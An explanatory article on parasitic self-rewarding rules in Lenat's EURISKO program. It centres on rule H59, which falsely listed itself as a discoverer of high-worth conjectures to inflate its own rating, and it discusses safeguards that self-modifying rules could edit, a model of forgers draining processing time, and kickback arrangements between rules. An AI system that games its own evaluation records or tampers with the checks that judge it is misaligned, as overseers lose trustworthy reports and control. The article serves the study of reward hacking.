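# Parasitic self-rewarding rules in evolving heuristic systems

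## How a program can rate and revise its own rules

A parasitic self-rewarding rule is a rule in a computer program that raises its own rating without doing useful work, which takes processing time from rules that do. Such rules are a hazard in programs that give each of their rules a numerical rating and let the rules create, judge and change one another. The best-known program of this kind is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. One of its rules, H59, is the best-known parasite; it added its own name to the discoverers of what other rules had found. Lenat described in *EURISKO* (1983) how the program worked and what it had produced in eight fields, including set theory, microchip design and the design of fleets for a science-fiction war game.

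### Rules of thumb, stored as data

The rules in EURISKO are heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try or how to judge a result in a given situation. Lenat (1982) held in *The Nature of Heuristics* that a useful heuristic needs an if-part, which describes the situation, and a then-part, which gives the action. One of his simplest examples is this: if a function f takes two inputs of the same kind, then define g(x) = f(x, x) and see how it behaves. Multiplication gives squaring, and addition gives doubling. Subtraction gives a function that is always zero, which is more a small conjecture than a new concept.

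The same heuristic works outside mathematics, and *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives examples from several fields. A compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) run on its own source code will probably produce a faster compiler. In chip design, one piece of metal can control both the gate above it and the gate below. In the war game, small fighters normally need a carrier to bring them to the battle, but a fighter that is also a carrier can bring itself. This design was so strong that the game's publishers changed the rules. Lenat admits, however, that EURISKO first found the design more or less by accident and rated it lower than it deserved.

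A program that rates and revises its own rules needs heuristics for judging as well as for generating. One of Lenat's judging rules rates a kind of object as more interesting if a normally slow operation runs fast on it. This rule favors lists over sets, because adding an item to a set requires first checking whether it is already there, and adding one to a list does not.

### Units, slots and two kinds of worth

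EURISKO held everything it worked with in units. A unit resembles a filled-in form, with a name and a series of labelled entries that Lenat calls slots. Set union had a unit. So did each kind of slot, and so did every heuristic. For the war game Lenat added 146 units by hand, among them EnergyGun, which describes a weapon that a ship can carry. These are some of its slots:

| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
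|---|---|---|
| IsA | defensive weapon type, offensive weapon type, physical game object | the classes to which an energy gun belongs |
| Worth | 100 (at first 500) | how useful energy guns are to ships |
| MyWorth | 400 (at first 500) | how useful the unit has been to EURISKO |
| MyCreator | DLenat | the person who typed the unit in, or the heuristic that made it |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981, 16:19 | when the unit came into being |

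The prefix "My" marks facts about the unit as a piece of the program. A slot called Creator, without the prefix, would hold the name of whoever invented the energy gun.

Worth and MyWorth both range from 0 to 1000, and they fell for different reasons. Many tens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless. Soon almost every ship had such armour, ships with energy guns lost, and Worth fell to 100. MyWorth fell because EURISKO had spent time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons, with little result. More generally, Lenat writes, MyWorth reflects how compact a unit has been, how little processor time it has wasted, how many interesting analogies have drawn on it and how many modifications of it proved useful. He gives no weights for these factors.

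For a heuristic, he refers simply to its Worth. The distinction matters less there, since a heuristic's whole job is to help the program. Below, "worth" means the number attached to a rule or concept that helps determine how much processing time it gets.

MyCreator recorded authorship, so heuristics could search for regularities across all the units that one person had entered, or across all of one new heuristic's attempts to produce examples.

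### The working cycle

EURISKO ran three loops, one inside another, and all three had the same shape: select something, work on it, review what happened.

The outermost loop chose a topic, a broad field such as games or number theory. Each topic had its own agenda, a ranked list of tasks, and the program stayed with one topic for minutes to (rarely) days of processor time. Lenat designed it this way because he thought that a researcher who drops a subject as soon as progress slows will make only superficial discoveries in it.

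EURISKO chose a task within a topic, such as finding prime numbers that read the same backwards. Each task had reasons for doing it, and these could become outdated, so EURISKO re-evaluated the top task on the agenda before starting it. If the task's rating fell below that of the next task, EURISKO put it back in the list and repeated the check with the new top task.

For each task, EURISKO gathered the heuristics attached to the task's concept or to any broader concept that included it. A task about energy guns could therefore use rules about weapons of every kind. The program tested each heuristic's if-part and, if it was satisfied, carried out the then-part. It stopped when the rules had finished or the allotted time and memory had run out.

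The program then reviewed the task in what Lenat calls a post-mortem, checking how many rules had succeeded and how long the task had taken. If the task had failed, the program usually put it back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed. The review was simpler for a single heuristic. The program noted the time and space the heuristic had used and the units it had created.

EURISKO used worth at more than one point in this cycle. When several relevant heuristics were waiting, it preferred those that were more specific, ran faster, interrupted the user less, were older, or had higher worth, other things being equal. Some heuristics also tested worth in their if-parts. One rule in Lenat's 1982 paper combines two operations only if both already have high worth, among other conditions, because combining any two operations would produce too many results. Heuristics usually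 earned high worth by producing useful results. Very general methods such as "generate and test" had fairly low worth in EURISKO because few of them had ever produced anything useful.

Miller and Drexler (1988) give the number a larger role in *Comparative Ecology*, which compares EURISKO with biological ecosystems and markets. They call the number "interestingness" and write that it determines how processing resources are allocated, so that heuristics compete for survival and influence. In Lenat's own list, worth is one preference among several. Even so, rules compete under a fixed time limit, because a rule that runs later may not run at all.

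### From AM to EURISKO

The arrangement grew out of the limits of an earlier program, AM, which Lenat finished in 1976. AM explored mathematics, starting with 115 concepts in set theory and, by Lenat's count, 243 heuristics. Its cycle was a simpler version of EURISKO's, with a single agenda. One task was to find examples of equal sets. AM tried random pairs and found very few that were equal, so another heuristic proposed a search for looser versions of equality. One of these was "has the same length as", which led to the idea of number. From there AM reached arithmetic, prime numbers and some well-known conjectures.

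AM's progress then slowed. It had only set-theory heuristics to guide its work in number theory, and it began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that a new field needs new heuristics, and that a program should discover them the way AM had discovered concepts.

AM could not rate or revise its own rules. Greiner (1981), who helped build EURISKO's underlying language, describes AM's heuristics in the draft *Overview of EURISKO* as a "fixed battery of built-in rules" and puts their number at 350. AM could not reason about or change the function that computed a concept's interest. Miller and Drexler make the same observation in evolutionary terms, noting that AM's judging rules altered and rated other things but did not themselves evolve.

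In EURISKO they did. Since every heuristic was a unit, any heuristic could take another as its subject. A heuristic that creates, changes or judges other heuristics is a meta-heuristic, but Lenat gave meta-heuristics no separate place in the program and saw no need to tell them apart from the rest. (EURISKO later defined the class for itself, mainly for what Lenat calls aesthetic reasons, and kept it because such rules turned out to take much longer on heuristics than on ordinary concepts. "Unfortunately for my philosophy", he remarks.)

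Getting this to work took years. At first each heuristic had one if-slot and one then-slot, many of which held more than a page of code, and random changes to code of that length almost always produced rubbish. Lenat fixed this by spreading the contents over dozens of specialised slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes then tended to make sense.

Lenat gives two examples of the result. In one, a meta-heuristic looks for any two slots of a unit that can hold the same type of value and writes a new heuristic about the case where the two values are equal. When applied to the unit for functions, which has slots for a first and a second input, it produces the f(x, x) rule described above. In the other, a heuristic called R26 operated on itself and produced a variant with one more condition, that plenty of processor time be available. The variant proved more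 useful because R26 was slow to run. R26 lost worth, the variant gained it, and EURISKO eventually archived R26, as Lenat intended for a rule that had produced a better one.

At least early on, EURISKO changed itself less than its design allowed. Greiner wrote in 1981 that nearly everything in the program was explicit and easy to modify, but that users still made almost all the significant changes. EURISKO could also modify its main control loop, but Lenat reports that its attempts to do so always ended in bugs.

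### Terms from learning theory and evolution

Credit assignment is the procedure for deciding which rules gain worth when a program finds something good. It is hard because many rules contribute to each discovery. Lenat estimated that each of AM's discoveries drew on 20 to 50 heuristics. Even people who know the program well can disagree about a single case. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, traces AM's discovery of prime numbers to a heuristic that defines the overlap of two concepts. Lenat traces it to one that looks for extreme cases, and adds that AM reached primes by more than one route.

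A replicator is anything that gives rise to copies of itself, with variations, and whose features affect how many copies there will be. Genes are the standard example. Miller and Drexler also treat EURISKO's heuristics as replicators, although the definition fits them only loosely, since one heuristic normally creates a new one by altering another.

Selection makes some replicators more numerous or more influential than others. EURISKO selected among its rules by the worth assigned to each, much as pressures such as predation and scarcity select among organisms in nature. Miller and Drexler use the term "ecosystem" only where replicators respond to one another as well as to fixed outside conditions. EURISKO meets that test because it used its rules to judge those same rules.

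In this setting, a parasite is a replicator or rule that consumes shared resources and produces nothing of value. In EURISKO, the shared resource is processing time.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. Miller and Drexler illustrate this with a tournament in which programs meet in pairs and repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 3 points each per move, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Over 200 moves, two programs that always cooperate earn 600 points each, but a lone defector among such programs earns 1,000 from each one it meets. Unconditional cooperation is therefore not stable, even though a population does well when all its members practise it.

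### Where the record is kept

EURISKO stored worth and authorship in slots, which its heuristics could edit. The basic operation for writing to a slot called for a justification of the new value, but as Lenat describes it, the justification concerned accuracy (whether the value came from other stored values, and how precise those were), not whether the rule writing the value would benefit. The rules also had full access to the code that did the judging. AM's heuristics could set the worth of a mathematical concept but could not rewrite one another or the function that computed interest, whereas a EURISKO heuristic could change the record that determined its own worth.

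## What Lenat reported about EURISKO

At least one of EURISKO's rules raised its own worth by tampering with the program's records. Lenat describes this in one paragraph of his 1983 paper, in a passage on EURISKO's search for better heuristics for finding heuristics.

### H59

The rule was H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO made for itself. Its worth quickly reached 999 on the scale that ends at 1000. Lenat's group was excited, and at first nobody could see what the rule did that was so good. They monitored it and eventually understood. Whenever a new conjecture received high worth, H59 put its own name down as one of the discoverers. (A conjecture here is a general statement that the program guesses from examples, such as that one Lisp function is a special case of another.)

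EURISKO judged a rule largely by its results, so it needed a record of which rule had produced what. AM had kept something similar. Greiner writes that AM stored the reasons for its actions with their products, and could then judge its procedures by how well the products did. Such a record is good evidence about a rule as long as each rule is credited only for its own work. H59 put its name on conjectures that other rules had produced, which is forged authorship, one form of self-reward. As Lenat tells it, once H59's name was on enough good conjectures, ordinary credit assignment raised the number in its worth slot, so the rule did not have to overwrite that number itself.

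H59 listed itself as one discoverer among several, so the rules that had made the discoveries stayed on the record. Lenat does not explain how EURISKO divided credit among several discoverers. If each received full credit, H59 harmed the other rules only by ranking above them. If they shared a fixed amount, each false listing also reduced the credit that went to the real discoverers.

Lenat's *Starting EURISKO* (1981) records a run from 20 March 1981 which suggests that a rule may have needed only a small change to credit itself falsely. A little under half of the tasks in the transcript, those labelled promising, have a CreditTo entry naming the rules that proposed them. The rules themselves supplied these names. H1, which looks for narrower versions of actions that succeed only occasionally, has its own name written into its code, and the line that adds a task to the agenda also credits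 H1. H7 proposes gathering data on any concept that has none. At task 74 it proposed gathering data on itself and was credited for the proposal. There was nothing wrong with this, since H7 had just proposed the same for many other units.

EURISKO made variants of H1 by picking one of H1's slots at random and changing something in it, which could alter the rule names in the code. At task 23 it picked the slot that creates conjectures. The code there based a new conjecture's worth partly on the worth of H1, and EURISKO replaced the name H1 with H1-2, so the new variant's conjectures would get part of their worth from H1-2 instead. Two tasks earlier, EURISKO had reported a similar swap in the slot that contains the credit line, but the code it then printed still credited H1. A program that changes names in this way could plausibly produce a rule that credits itself for work it did not do. This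 is a guess about H59's origin, since no rule with that number appears in the run's first 118 tasks.

The same transcript shows how a heuristic's high worth could raise the priority of tasks it proposed. When H1 adds a task, it sets its priority with a function called AverageWorths, which takes the concept under study and H1 itself. The figures in the run fit a plain average. EURISKO made two altered copies of a unit called Abbrev, with worths of 283 and 26 instead of the original 300, and the tasks to study them got priorities of 492 and 363. These are the midpoints between each copy's worth and 700, which seems to have been the usual worth of a heuristic in that run. If the worth of a rule that proposed tasks this way rose from 700 to 999, the priority of each task would rise by about 150 points. Lenat does not say whether H59 proposed any tasks.

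EURISKO did have a check on rules that produced bad results. One rule in the transcript, labeled "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", runs after a task that creates new units. It collects the rules credited with those units, picks out any whose past results have all been barren, and deletes those whose worth has fallen to 175 or below. This check would probably have missed H59, which added its name only to conjectures that already had high worth and so was never credited with bad ones.

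### Safeguards that the rules could edit

Lenat found this general kind of cheating "particularly difficult to prevent". A test that compared each signature with the list of rules that took part in the task would itself be part of EURISKO, either a heuristic or some Lisp code, and EURISKO's rules had full access to the program's code. Any rule that could forge a signature could in principle also change the test, as well as a second test that guarded the first.

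Lenat argues that the rules could do this, but he reports no case in which a rule disabled a safeguard. The same paper does give good evidence that EURISKO edited its own working code, often badly. Lisp has two functions for comparing things. EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, and EQ, which is faster, checks whether they are the same object. EURISKO conjectured correctly that EQ is a special case of EQUAL, then went through its own code substituting one for the other. Most changes from EQ to EQUAL were useless, and most changes from EQUAL to EQ were "downright bugs", though a few of the edits improved the program.

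A worse problem arose when EURISKO worked out the concept of an atom, Lisp's basic indivisible object. It could then overwrite part of the data attached to atoms, and doing so destroyed the environment it was running in. Lenat remarks that it was hard to stop the program from using this ability once it had it. As far as Lenat reports, no rule gained worth from the damage, so this was not self-reward, but it does show that the worry about safeguards was practical.

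Although EURISKO had full access to its own code, it succeeded in rewriting functions only when units described them, with the code split into short pieces. By 1983, only about half of its functions had such units. EURISKO could therefore have easily made useful changes to a safeguard written as an ordinary heuristic, but it would more likely have broken one buried in a long function.

Lenat's group settled on "a small 'meta-level' of protected code" that the rest of the system could not modify. Code like this, which judges rules that cannot modify it, is a protected evaluator. It was an exception to the design of EURISKO, which treated rules about rules like any other rules, and Miller and Drexler later objected to the loss of flexibility. Lenat describes the protected code in one sentence, without listing what it contained or saying whether forged authorship stopped once it was in place.

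### The rule against machine-made rules

Lenat calls his other example even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. The problem, in Lenat's words, "solved itself", because the heuristic was itself machine-made and EURISKO happened to choose it as one of the first to delete.

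Just before this, Lenat describes an ordinary mistake that helps show how a program might arrive at such a rule. EURISKO had tried to broaden a successful heuristic, H12, by replacing AND with OR in its quick preliminary test of relevance. The new version passed the preliminary test much more often, but it passed the thorough test no more often than H12 did, and the preliminary test took about as long as before. EURISKO deleted the new version and then wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's if-part, another prohibited broadening the preliminary test at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in a slot.

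These lessons range from narrow to sweeping. Because most of them would be wrong or too extreme, EURISKO gave each new heuristic only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how it performed. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of the one about the preliminary test. The rule against machine-made rules looks like a lesson of this kind taken much too far, although Lenat does not describe the experiment that produced it.

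EURISKO could use performance records to detect the failed version of H12, whose failures they showed, but not H59, whose record looked excellent because H59 had written part of it. Records hardly mattered for the rule against machine-made rules, where the outcome depended on the order of deletion. If EURISKO had reached that rule last, it would have deleted every other heuristic it had made. Lenat says only that the rule was among the first deleted, so a few others may have been deleted before it.

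The two cases are also opposing evidence about self-reward. H59 raised its own worth, and people had to intervene to stop it. The rule against machine-made rules applied to itself and so removed itself, without gaining any worth. A program whose rules can act on themselves will sometimes produce a rule that gains worth by doing so and sometimes a rule that doesn't, and selection can keep only the rule that gains.

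### Reports of infinite loops

According to Miller and Drexler, Lenat also reported that EURISKO, in long runs, "consistently invented ways to enter infinite loops of one sort or another". They treat these loops and H59 as one problem, the evolution of parasites. They cite no source for the report, and Lenat's 1983 paper contains no such statement. They may well have heard it from him or from people who knew the program. Miller worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, which Lenat thanks for computing facilities, and Drexler was a visiting scholar at Stanford.

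"Infinite loop" can mean two different things here. It usually means code that repeats its steps without ever stopping, but it could also mean a mutual-reward loop, in which two or more rules raise one another's worth without any outside success. For example, one heuristic might raise the worth of every rule that helps to judge heuristics, while a second raises the worth of every rule that has made many favorable judgments. Each might stop after a second, but every time the program runs the pair, both may gain worth and a better claim to run again.

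Rules in a mutual-reward loop are parasites in the full sense, because they gain worth from useless activity and the program then gives them more time for it. A rule whose calculation never halts need not be parasitic. In EURISKO it would normally use up its allotted time without producing a result, earn a bad record, and lose worth, like any other slow and useless rule.

Lenat's 1983 discussion of infinite loops concerns code or simulations that fail to end. EURISKO recorded the average time and memory each of its functions used, and how much these varied. A function that ran far outside its usual range might be stuck, even if its code had no obvious endless recursion or circular list. Lenat counts this as one of three benefits of describing the program's control structure in units. He also labelled some algorithms "PossiblyLooping" in the units that held them. He does not say how often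 EURISKO caught a loop this way.

The records did reveal another fault many times. Each heuristic was supposed to take about a minute, with a preliminary relevance test much quicker than its thorough one. In heuristics that EURISKO had made, the preliminary test was often too slow, which the program could detect and correct. These rules wasted time because their tests were badly built, and the wasted time brought them no reward. Timing records would not help detect a mutual-reward loop, because every rule in it may finish on schedule.

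Lenat added three heuristics to the war game by hand. H61 checked whether a simulated battle was over, H62 tried to project its outcome, and H63 looked for infinite loops. One of their methods was to track the two sides' relative strength. If one side's advantage kept growing, they could project a winner. If the strengths stayed much the same for several rounds, they could project an infinite loop, by which Lenat means a draw.

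Such draws were possible. In one simulation, a lifeboat was the only ship left on its side, and it was too small and agile for the enemy to hit. EURISKO included such a ship from then on. In the final of the 1981 tournament, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, he could leave the unhittable ship in front, withdraw and repair all the others, and effectively start again, as many times as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered. The tactic was legal in the game and had nothing to do with how EURISKO rated its rules.

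The nearest thing in the paper to a circle among rules also comes from the war game. After each battle, EURISKO proposed several design rules that might explain the result and tested them by building new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. Sometimes fleet A beat fleet B, B beat C, and C beat A. EURISKO then kept all the rules involved and tried a very different design next. It also lowered the rules' worth somewhat, whereas a mutual-reward loop would raise the worth of its members.

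Two other remarks by Lenat could be the source of what Miller and Drexler heard. In one, he says that EURISKO's changes to its control loop caused bugs. He blames the program's poor knowledge of programming and of how learning works, but does not say what kind of bugs they were. In the other, he says that EURISKO would eventually start "thrashing", or doing a lot of work without making progress, if it could not keep adding new kinds of slot. That would explain trouble in long runs by how the program represented knowledge, without involving parasites. Until someone finds a fuller statement from Lenat, the infinite loops are weak evidence for mutual reward.

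### How the later account differs

H59 is probably seen as a case of evolution gone wrong in large part because of Miller and Drexler's retelling, which differs from Lenat's paragraph in several details.

| | Lenat, 1983 | Miller and Drexler, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | one of the first heuristics that EURISKO made | a meta-heuristic |
| What it signed | conjectures with high worth | heuristics that EURISKO judged interesting |
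| Rating it reached | 999, nearly the highest possible | the maximum |
| Remedy | a small level of protected code | hand-tuned sets of meta-heuristics, with some on a frozen level |

The difference in rating is minor, but the accounts also differ on what the rule put its name on, which matters more. Putting its name on new heuristics would credit it as a parent of other rules, which is close to how EURISKO's rules multiplied, whereas putting its name on conjectures would credit it only with discoveries. Miller and Drexler's version fits their view of heuristics as replicators rather better than Lenat's original does, but Lenat was there, so his version should stand.

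Their word "meta-heuristic" is also doubtful. Lenat introduces his two bugs as one example from each of the program's two higher levels, discovering heuristics for a particular field and discovering heuristics about finding heuristics. If he gives them in that order, H59 belonged to the lower of these levels. But any heuristic in EURISKO could take another as its subject, so the label may not matter much.

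Miller and Drexler say explicitly that a rule listed as the creator of interesting things came to count as interesting itself, a step Lenat leaves to the reader. They also mention hand-tuning, which Lenat does not describe as a remedy for H59, though he describes something very similar elsewhere.

### How much weight the case can bear

There is little reason to doubt that something like Lenat's account of H59 happened, although it makes a good anecdote and may have helped EURISKO's reputation for cleverness. Lenat built the program, and his group watched the rule at work. The mechanism he describes is simple and fits the way EURISKO kept its records. The story also reveals a fault in his own system, which he had no need to mention.

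It is much harder to say how serious the incident was, because Lenat gives no log or date for the run. He does not say what worth H59 started with, how many conjectures it added its name to, how long this lasted or how much processing time it used. His phrase "this generic type" suggests that there were other cases, or at least that his group expected them, but H59 is the only one he describes. He reports that H59 gained a great deal of worth but not that it copied itself or had variants, so his account does not show a lineage of parasites spreading through a population.

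Lenat estimated that in elementary mathematics EURISKO spent about half its time on useful theorems, objects and operations, and the rest about equally on awful concepts and on attempts at new heuristics and slots. The wasted time is not extra evidence of parasites, because searching an unfamiliar field is wasteful even when every rule is credited only for its own work. After about 500 hours in mathematics, EURISKO had considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, of which only 11 were valuable new heuristics.

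Lenat's group investigated H59 because its worth was extraordinarily high. A rule that only occasionally took false credit and settled at a worth of 700 would have looked much like the ordinary heuristics in the March 1981 run, and perhaps nobody would have monitored it. We therefore can't tell from Lenat's paragraph whether H59 was the only rule of its kind or just the most conspicuous.

Lenat also took part in the selection himself. During the work on the war game, he let EURISKO run overnight on one or more machines and reviewed the results each morning, after about every 12 hours of machine time. He removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". The fleet designs took 1,300 hours, so at that rate he would have done this more than a hundred times. He credited the tournament win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to EURISKO. He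 thought some of the flaws he caught would have wasted an inordinate amount of time before the program corrected them itself.

Miller and Drexler write that Lenat himself selected among the protected meta-heuristics by the behavior they encouraged, and gave processors to the versions of EURISKO that he found more promising. So a rule's worth was never the only thing that decided whether it lasted. At least in the war-game runs, Lenat checked the rules every morning and could remove a useless one even if it had a high rating. He does not say whether he did the same during the run that produced H59.

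Because Lenat culled rules, EURISKO can't show how far self-rewarding rules would have spread if left alone. They might have taken over within days without his culling, or they might have been rare, and almost all the rules he removed might have been ordinary ones that happened to be wrong. A count of the rules he removed, with his reasons, would have resolved much of this uncertainty, but he did not publish one.

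### The recovered source code

For four decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check any of this. He guarded EURISKO's source code closely, and in later years he said that he had kept no copy. He died in August 2023. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by a programmer called White_Flame, describes how a search that November for the AM file names given in Lenat's thesis led to SAILDART. This archive of old files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory held Lenat's files, including AM, EURISKO and material for the war game. Earlier searches had missed them because they were password-protected until his death. The transcript of March 1981 and Greiner's draft come from the same archive.

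Another programmer, seveno4, then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes", according to White_Flame. It runs on Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system for which Lenat wrote it. A public repository holds Lenat's code with instructions for compiling and running it. H59 does not appear in White_Flame's account or the repository's instructions, nor does any report of the running program forging authorship. It is not known whether the rule survives in Lenat's files.

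H59 may not be in the files that start the program, because EURISKO made it during a run. It would survive only if Lenat later saved the program's state or copied the rule into a later version. Its name is also an uncertain guide to finding it. In the run of 20 March 1981, the numbered heuristics go up to H12, and EURISKO's variants have names such as H1-1. H59 has a plain number, like H61 to H63, which Lenat wrote by hand for the war game. If he numbered heuristics in order, H59 appeared after the March run and before H61 to H63, probably in the spring of 1981, since the war-game units whose dates he prints are from that June.

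Reproducing the behavior would be more informative than finding the rule. EURISKO makes some changes at random, so one run in which no rule forged credit would mean little. A proper test would need many long runs with no one culling the results. The experimenter would log every change to a record of authorship or credit, the rule that made it, and the rules that had worked on the task. Any rule that added its own name to work in which it had no part would count as a forger, whatever its number. The experimenter would first have to check whether the recovered version contains Lenat's protected code, which might prevent another H59 from arising.

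## Why a rule that rewards itself spreads

Lenat described H59 as a strange bug, but Miller and Drexler saw it as the natural result of EURISKO's design. If they are right, deleting one such rule does little good, because the program will favor the next one that turns up.

### Claims from nothing

They argue that a rule's worth gives it a claim on processing time, much as money gives its holder a claim on goods. Some of EURISKO's rules could also assert worth, meaning they could set this number. A rule that does this for its own benefit can gain a new claim without finding anything useful, and that claim counts for as much as one that another rule earned by a discovery. Since the computer has no more time to give, the extra time has to come from the other rules.

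A rule that gains worth easily will overtake rules that must produce useful results to gain it. The program runs the easily rewarded rule more often and is more likely to build new rules from it, and some of those will inherit its way of gaining worth.

In the run that Lenat (1981) logged on 20 March, EURISKO's random edits changed the worth of three copied units without any experience with the copies to justify the new values. Two were altered copies of Abbrev, and the third was a copy of the unit that described worth itself, which got 272 instead of 300. All three values went down, so no rule benefited, but the same kind of edit could have raised a rule's worth with no evidence to support the increase.

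Miller and Drexler use this reasoning to compare very different systems. They examine a population's conditions, work out which strategy would be evolutionarily stable under them, and expect that strategy to become common. They conclude that this strategy is "teeth and armor" among animals, being productive and wary in an idealized market, and self-reward in EURISKO. They apply the term "evolutionarily stable" to broad classes of strategy, so a rule that forges authorship and a rule that overwrites its own worth count as using the same strategy. They also measure a replicator's success by how much it can affect its surroundings, so a rule can succeed by their measure without producing any copies.

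The paper warns that many of its points are hypotheses that still need testing. Its entry for EURISKO is based on little more than H59 and the reported infinite loops.

### How much time forgers can take

A small model illustrates how large the effect could be. Neither Lenat nor Miller and Drexler developed this model.

In a simple model, a program divides processing time among its rules in proportion to their worth. It has N honest rules, all equally good at finding things. Each find adds a fixed credit, c, to the worth of every rule named as its creator, and every rule loses a fixed fraction, d, of its worth in each cycle. The program also has k forgers, which find nothing but are falsely named as creators of a fraction p of all finds.

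Suppose N honest rules make F finds in a cycle, and each find earns credit c. Each honest rule makes F/N finds and earns cF/N. A forger that signs a fraction p of the finds earns cpF, which is pN times as much. With 100 honest rules, a forger that signs one find in ten earns ten times as much as an honest rule.

Worth stops changing when the credit a rule earns in a cycle equals what it loses. For an honest rule this happens at a worth of cF/(dN), and for a forger at cpF/d. The honest rules together then have cF/d, and the forgers together have kp times that. So the forgers hold this share of the processing time:

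kp / (1 + kp)

The table shows what is left for real work.

| Forgers (k) | Fraction of finds each signs (p) | Time left for honest rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |

The formula no longer contains N, so a large honest population offers no protection. One forger that signs everything takes half the time whether there are ten honest rules or ten thousand, because a larger population only divides the same honest credit among more rules. Forgers can also spread quickly. If nine such forgers start with no worth and rules lose 5 percent of their worth per cycle, the honest rules are down to about a quarter of the time after 20 cycles.

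The total worth in the program ends up the same as before the parasitic rules appeared. The other rules make fewer discoveries, but each discovery now adds worth to more rules, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Someone monitoring only the total would therefore miss a 90% drop in the program's output.

EURISKO may instead have split a fixed credit equally among a find's listed creators. Splitting does not change the shares of time when parasitic rules add their names to every find, so nine of them still take nine tenths. But a single parasitic rule that adds its name to only a tenth of all finds gets 5 percent of the time instead of 9.

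### Where the model is too simple

In the model, signing takes almost no time, which seems a fair assumption for EURISKO. Adding a name to a slot is one small change to a stored list. By comparison, Lenat reports that only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting in microchip design, and that simulating a single battle in the war game took 2 to 30 minutes. If forging were slow, a forger would gain on an honest rule only if it could sign finds faster than the honest rule could make them.

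It also assumes that p stays fixed, but selection would probably raise p, since variants that sign more finds gain more worth. But forgers depend on other rules to make the finds. If rules could change from one type to the other, and each forger signed only a tenth of all finds, honest rules would gain more worth than forgers whenever fewer than ten honest rules were left. A population of 100 would settle at about 10 honest rules and 90 forgers, with a tenth of the time going to real work. So forged authorship is a weaker case of Miller and Drexler's stable strategy than a rule overwriting its own worth, which works even if no other rule finds anything.

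Worth has no upper limit in the model, but EURISKO capped it at 1,000, which changes the result a good deal. Suppose there are 50 honest rules with a worth of 700 each, the usual figure for heuristics in the March run, and any credit above 1,000 is lost. The total still settles at 35,000. One forger that signs everything can now hold only 1,000 of that total, which gives it 3 percent of the time instead of half. Nine forgers hold 26 percent instead of 90, and it takes 32 to leave honest rules with less than a tenth. With a ceiling, forging becomes a serious problem only if forgers multiply.

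EURISKO also did not divide time strictly in proportion to worth, which was only one of the factors it used to choose the next rule. When a rule finished early, the others could use the remaining time. H59 probably used little time. It could have done more damage by pushing other rules so far down the list that time ran out before their turn, or by serving as a model for new heuristics. The formula is therefore best read as a result about a simpler kind of program, and it very likely overstates how much H59 harmed EURISKO.

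### Processing time as a commons

Miller and Drexler also compare the problem to the "tragedy of the commons", a phrase they take from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay. The standard example is a pasture open to all herders. A herder who adds an animal gets its full value, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so everyone adds animals until the pasture is ruined. In EURISKO the shared resource is processing time. A rule that uses more of it leaves less for other rules and is barely harmed itself.

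In the model, 100 honest rules each earn 1 percent of all credit. If one of them becomes a forger that signs everything, it earns fifty times as much. The program then makes half as many finds, and the other 99 rules earn about half of what they did. A rule still gains by forging when others forge too, since each of nine forgers earns ten times the original amount.

If 99 of the 100 rules become forgers, each again earns 1 percent of all credit, as at the start, but the program makes only one hundredth as many discoveries. The comparison with a pasture is only partly accurate here, because herders who overgraze end up poorer, while the rules keep the same worth and the loss falls on the person who ran the program to get discoveries. The rules' scores would not show this loss.

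A different simulation by Miller and Drexler helps explain why the damage doesn't correct itself. A population of players used three strategies in a repeated game of cooperation and defection. Suckers always cooperate, con men always defect, and tit-for-tat players start by cooperating and then copy the opponent's last move. The con men multiplied at first because they could exploit the suckers. Once suckers were scarce, the con men did badly, and tit for tat drove them to extinction.

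Forgers in the authorship model don't face this reversal. When finds become scarce, every rule's credit falls in the same proportion, so forgers keep their relative advantage. The honest rules also have no counterpart to tit for tat, since they can't stop a forger from signing. A rule that checked signatures could serve as one, but in EURISKO other rules could have altered it too.

### Kickbacks to a favorable judge

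Miller and Drexler argue that forbidding rules from raising their own worth would not solve the problem, because rules would then come to reward one another in "conspiracies" that nobody had planned.

One example is a kickback between two rules. Suppose a judging rule, J, gives high ratings to heuristics that run fast, and A is a fast heuristic. By chance, EURISKO produces a variant of A that also lists J as a creator of whatever the variant finds. J's worth rises, so the program runs J earlier and more often. J's ratings then have more influence on which rules get time to run, which benefits the variant, among others.

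The kickback increases J's influence relative to other judges, perhaps including some that rate heuristics on more useful qualities than speed. Unlike a bribe, it doesn't change how J rates fast heuristics. None of this requires a change to J's code, so inspecting J would not reveal the arrangement.

Every other fast heuristic also benefits from J's rise, including those that pay J nothing. Miller and Drexler don't discuss this difficulty here, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the free-rider problem, in which a benefit reaches everyone and so each can leave it to others to pay. If a kickback cost the payer something, heuristics that didn't pay would do better than those that did, and kickbacks would tend to die out unless J favored very few rules.

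Whether a kickback reduced a rule's own credit in EURISKO depends on how the program divided credit. If every named creator got the full amount, A's variant would lose nothing by naming J, and free riders would have no advantage over it. If creators split a fixed amount, the variant would give up half of its credit on every find. Kickbacks are therefore most likely where rules can most easily create worth.

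### Two rules that reward each other

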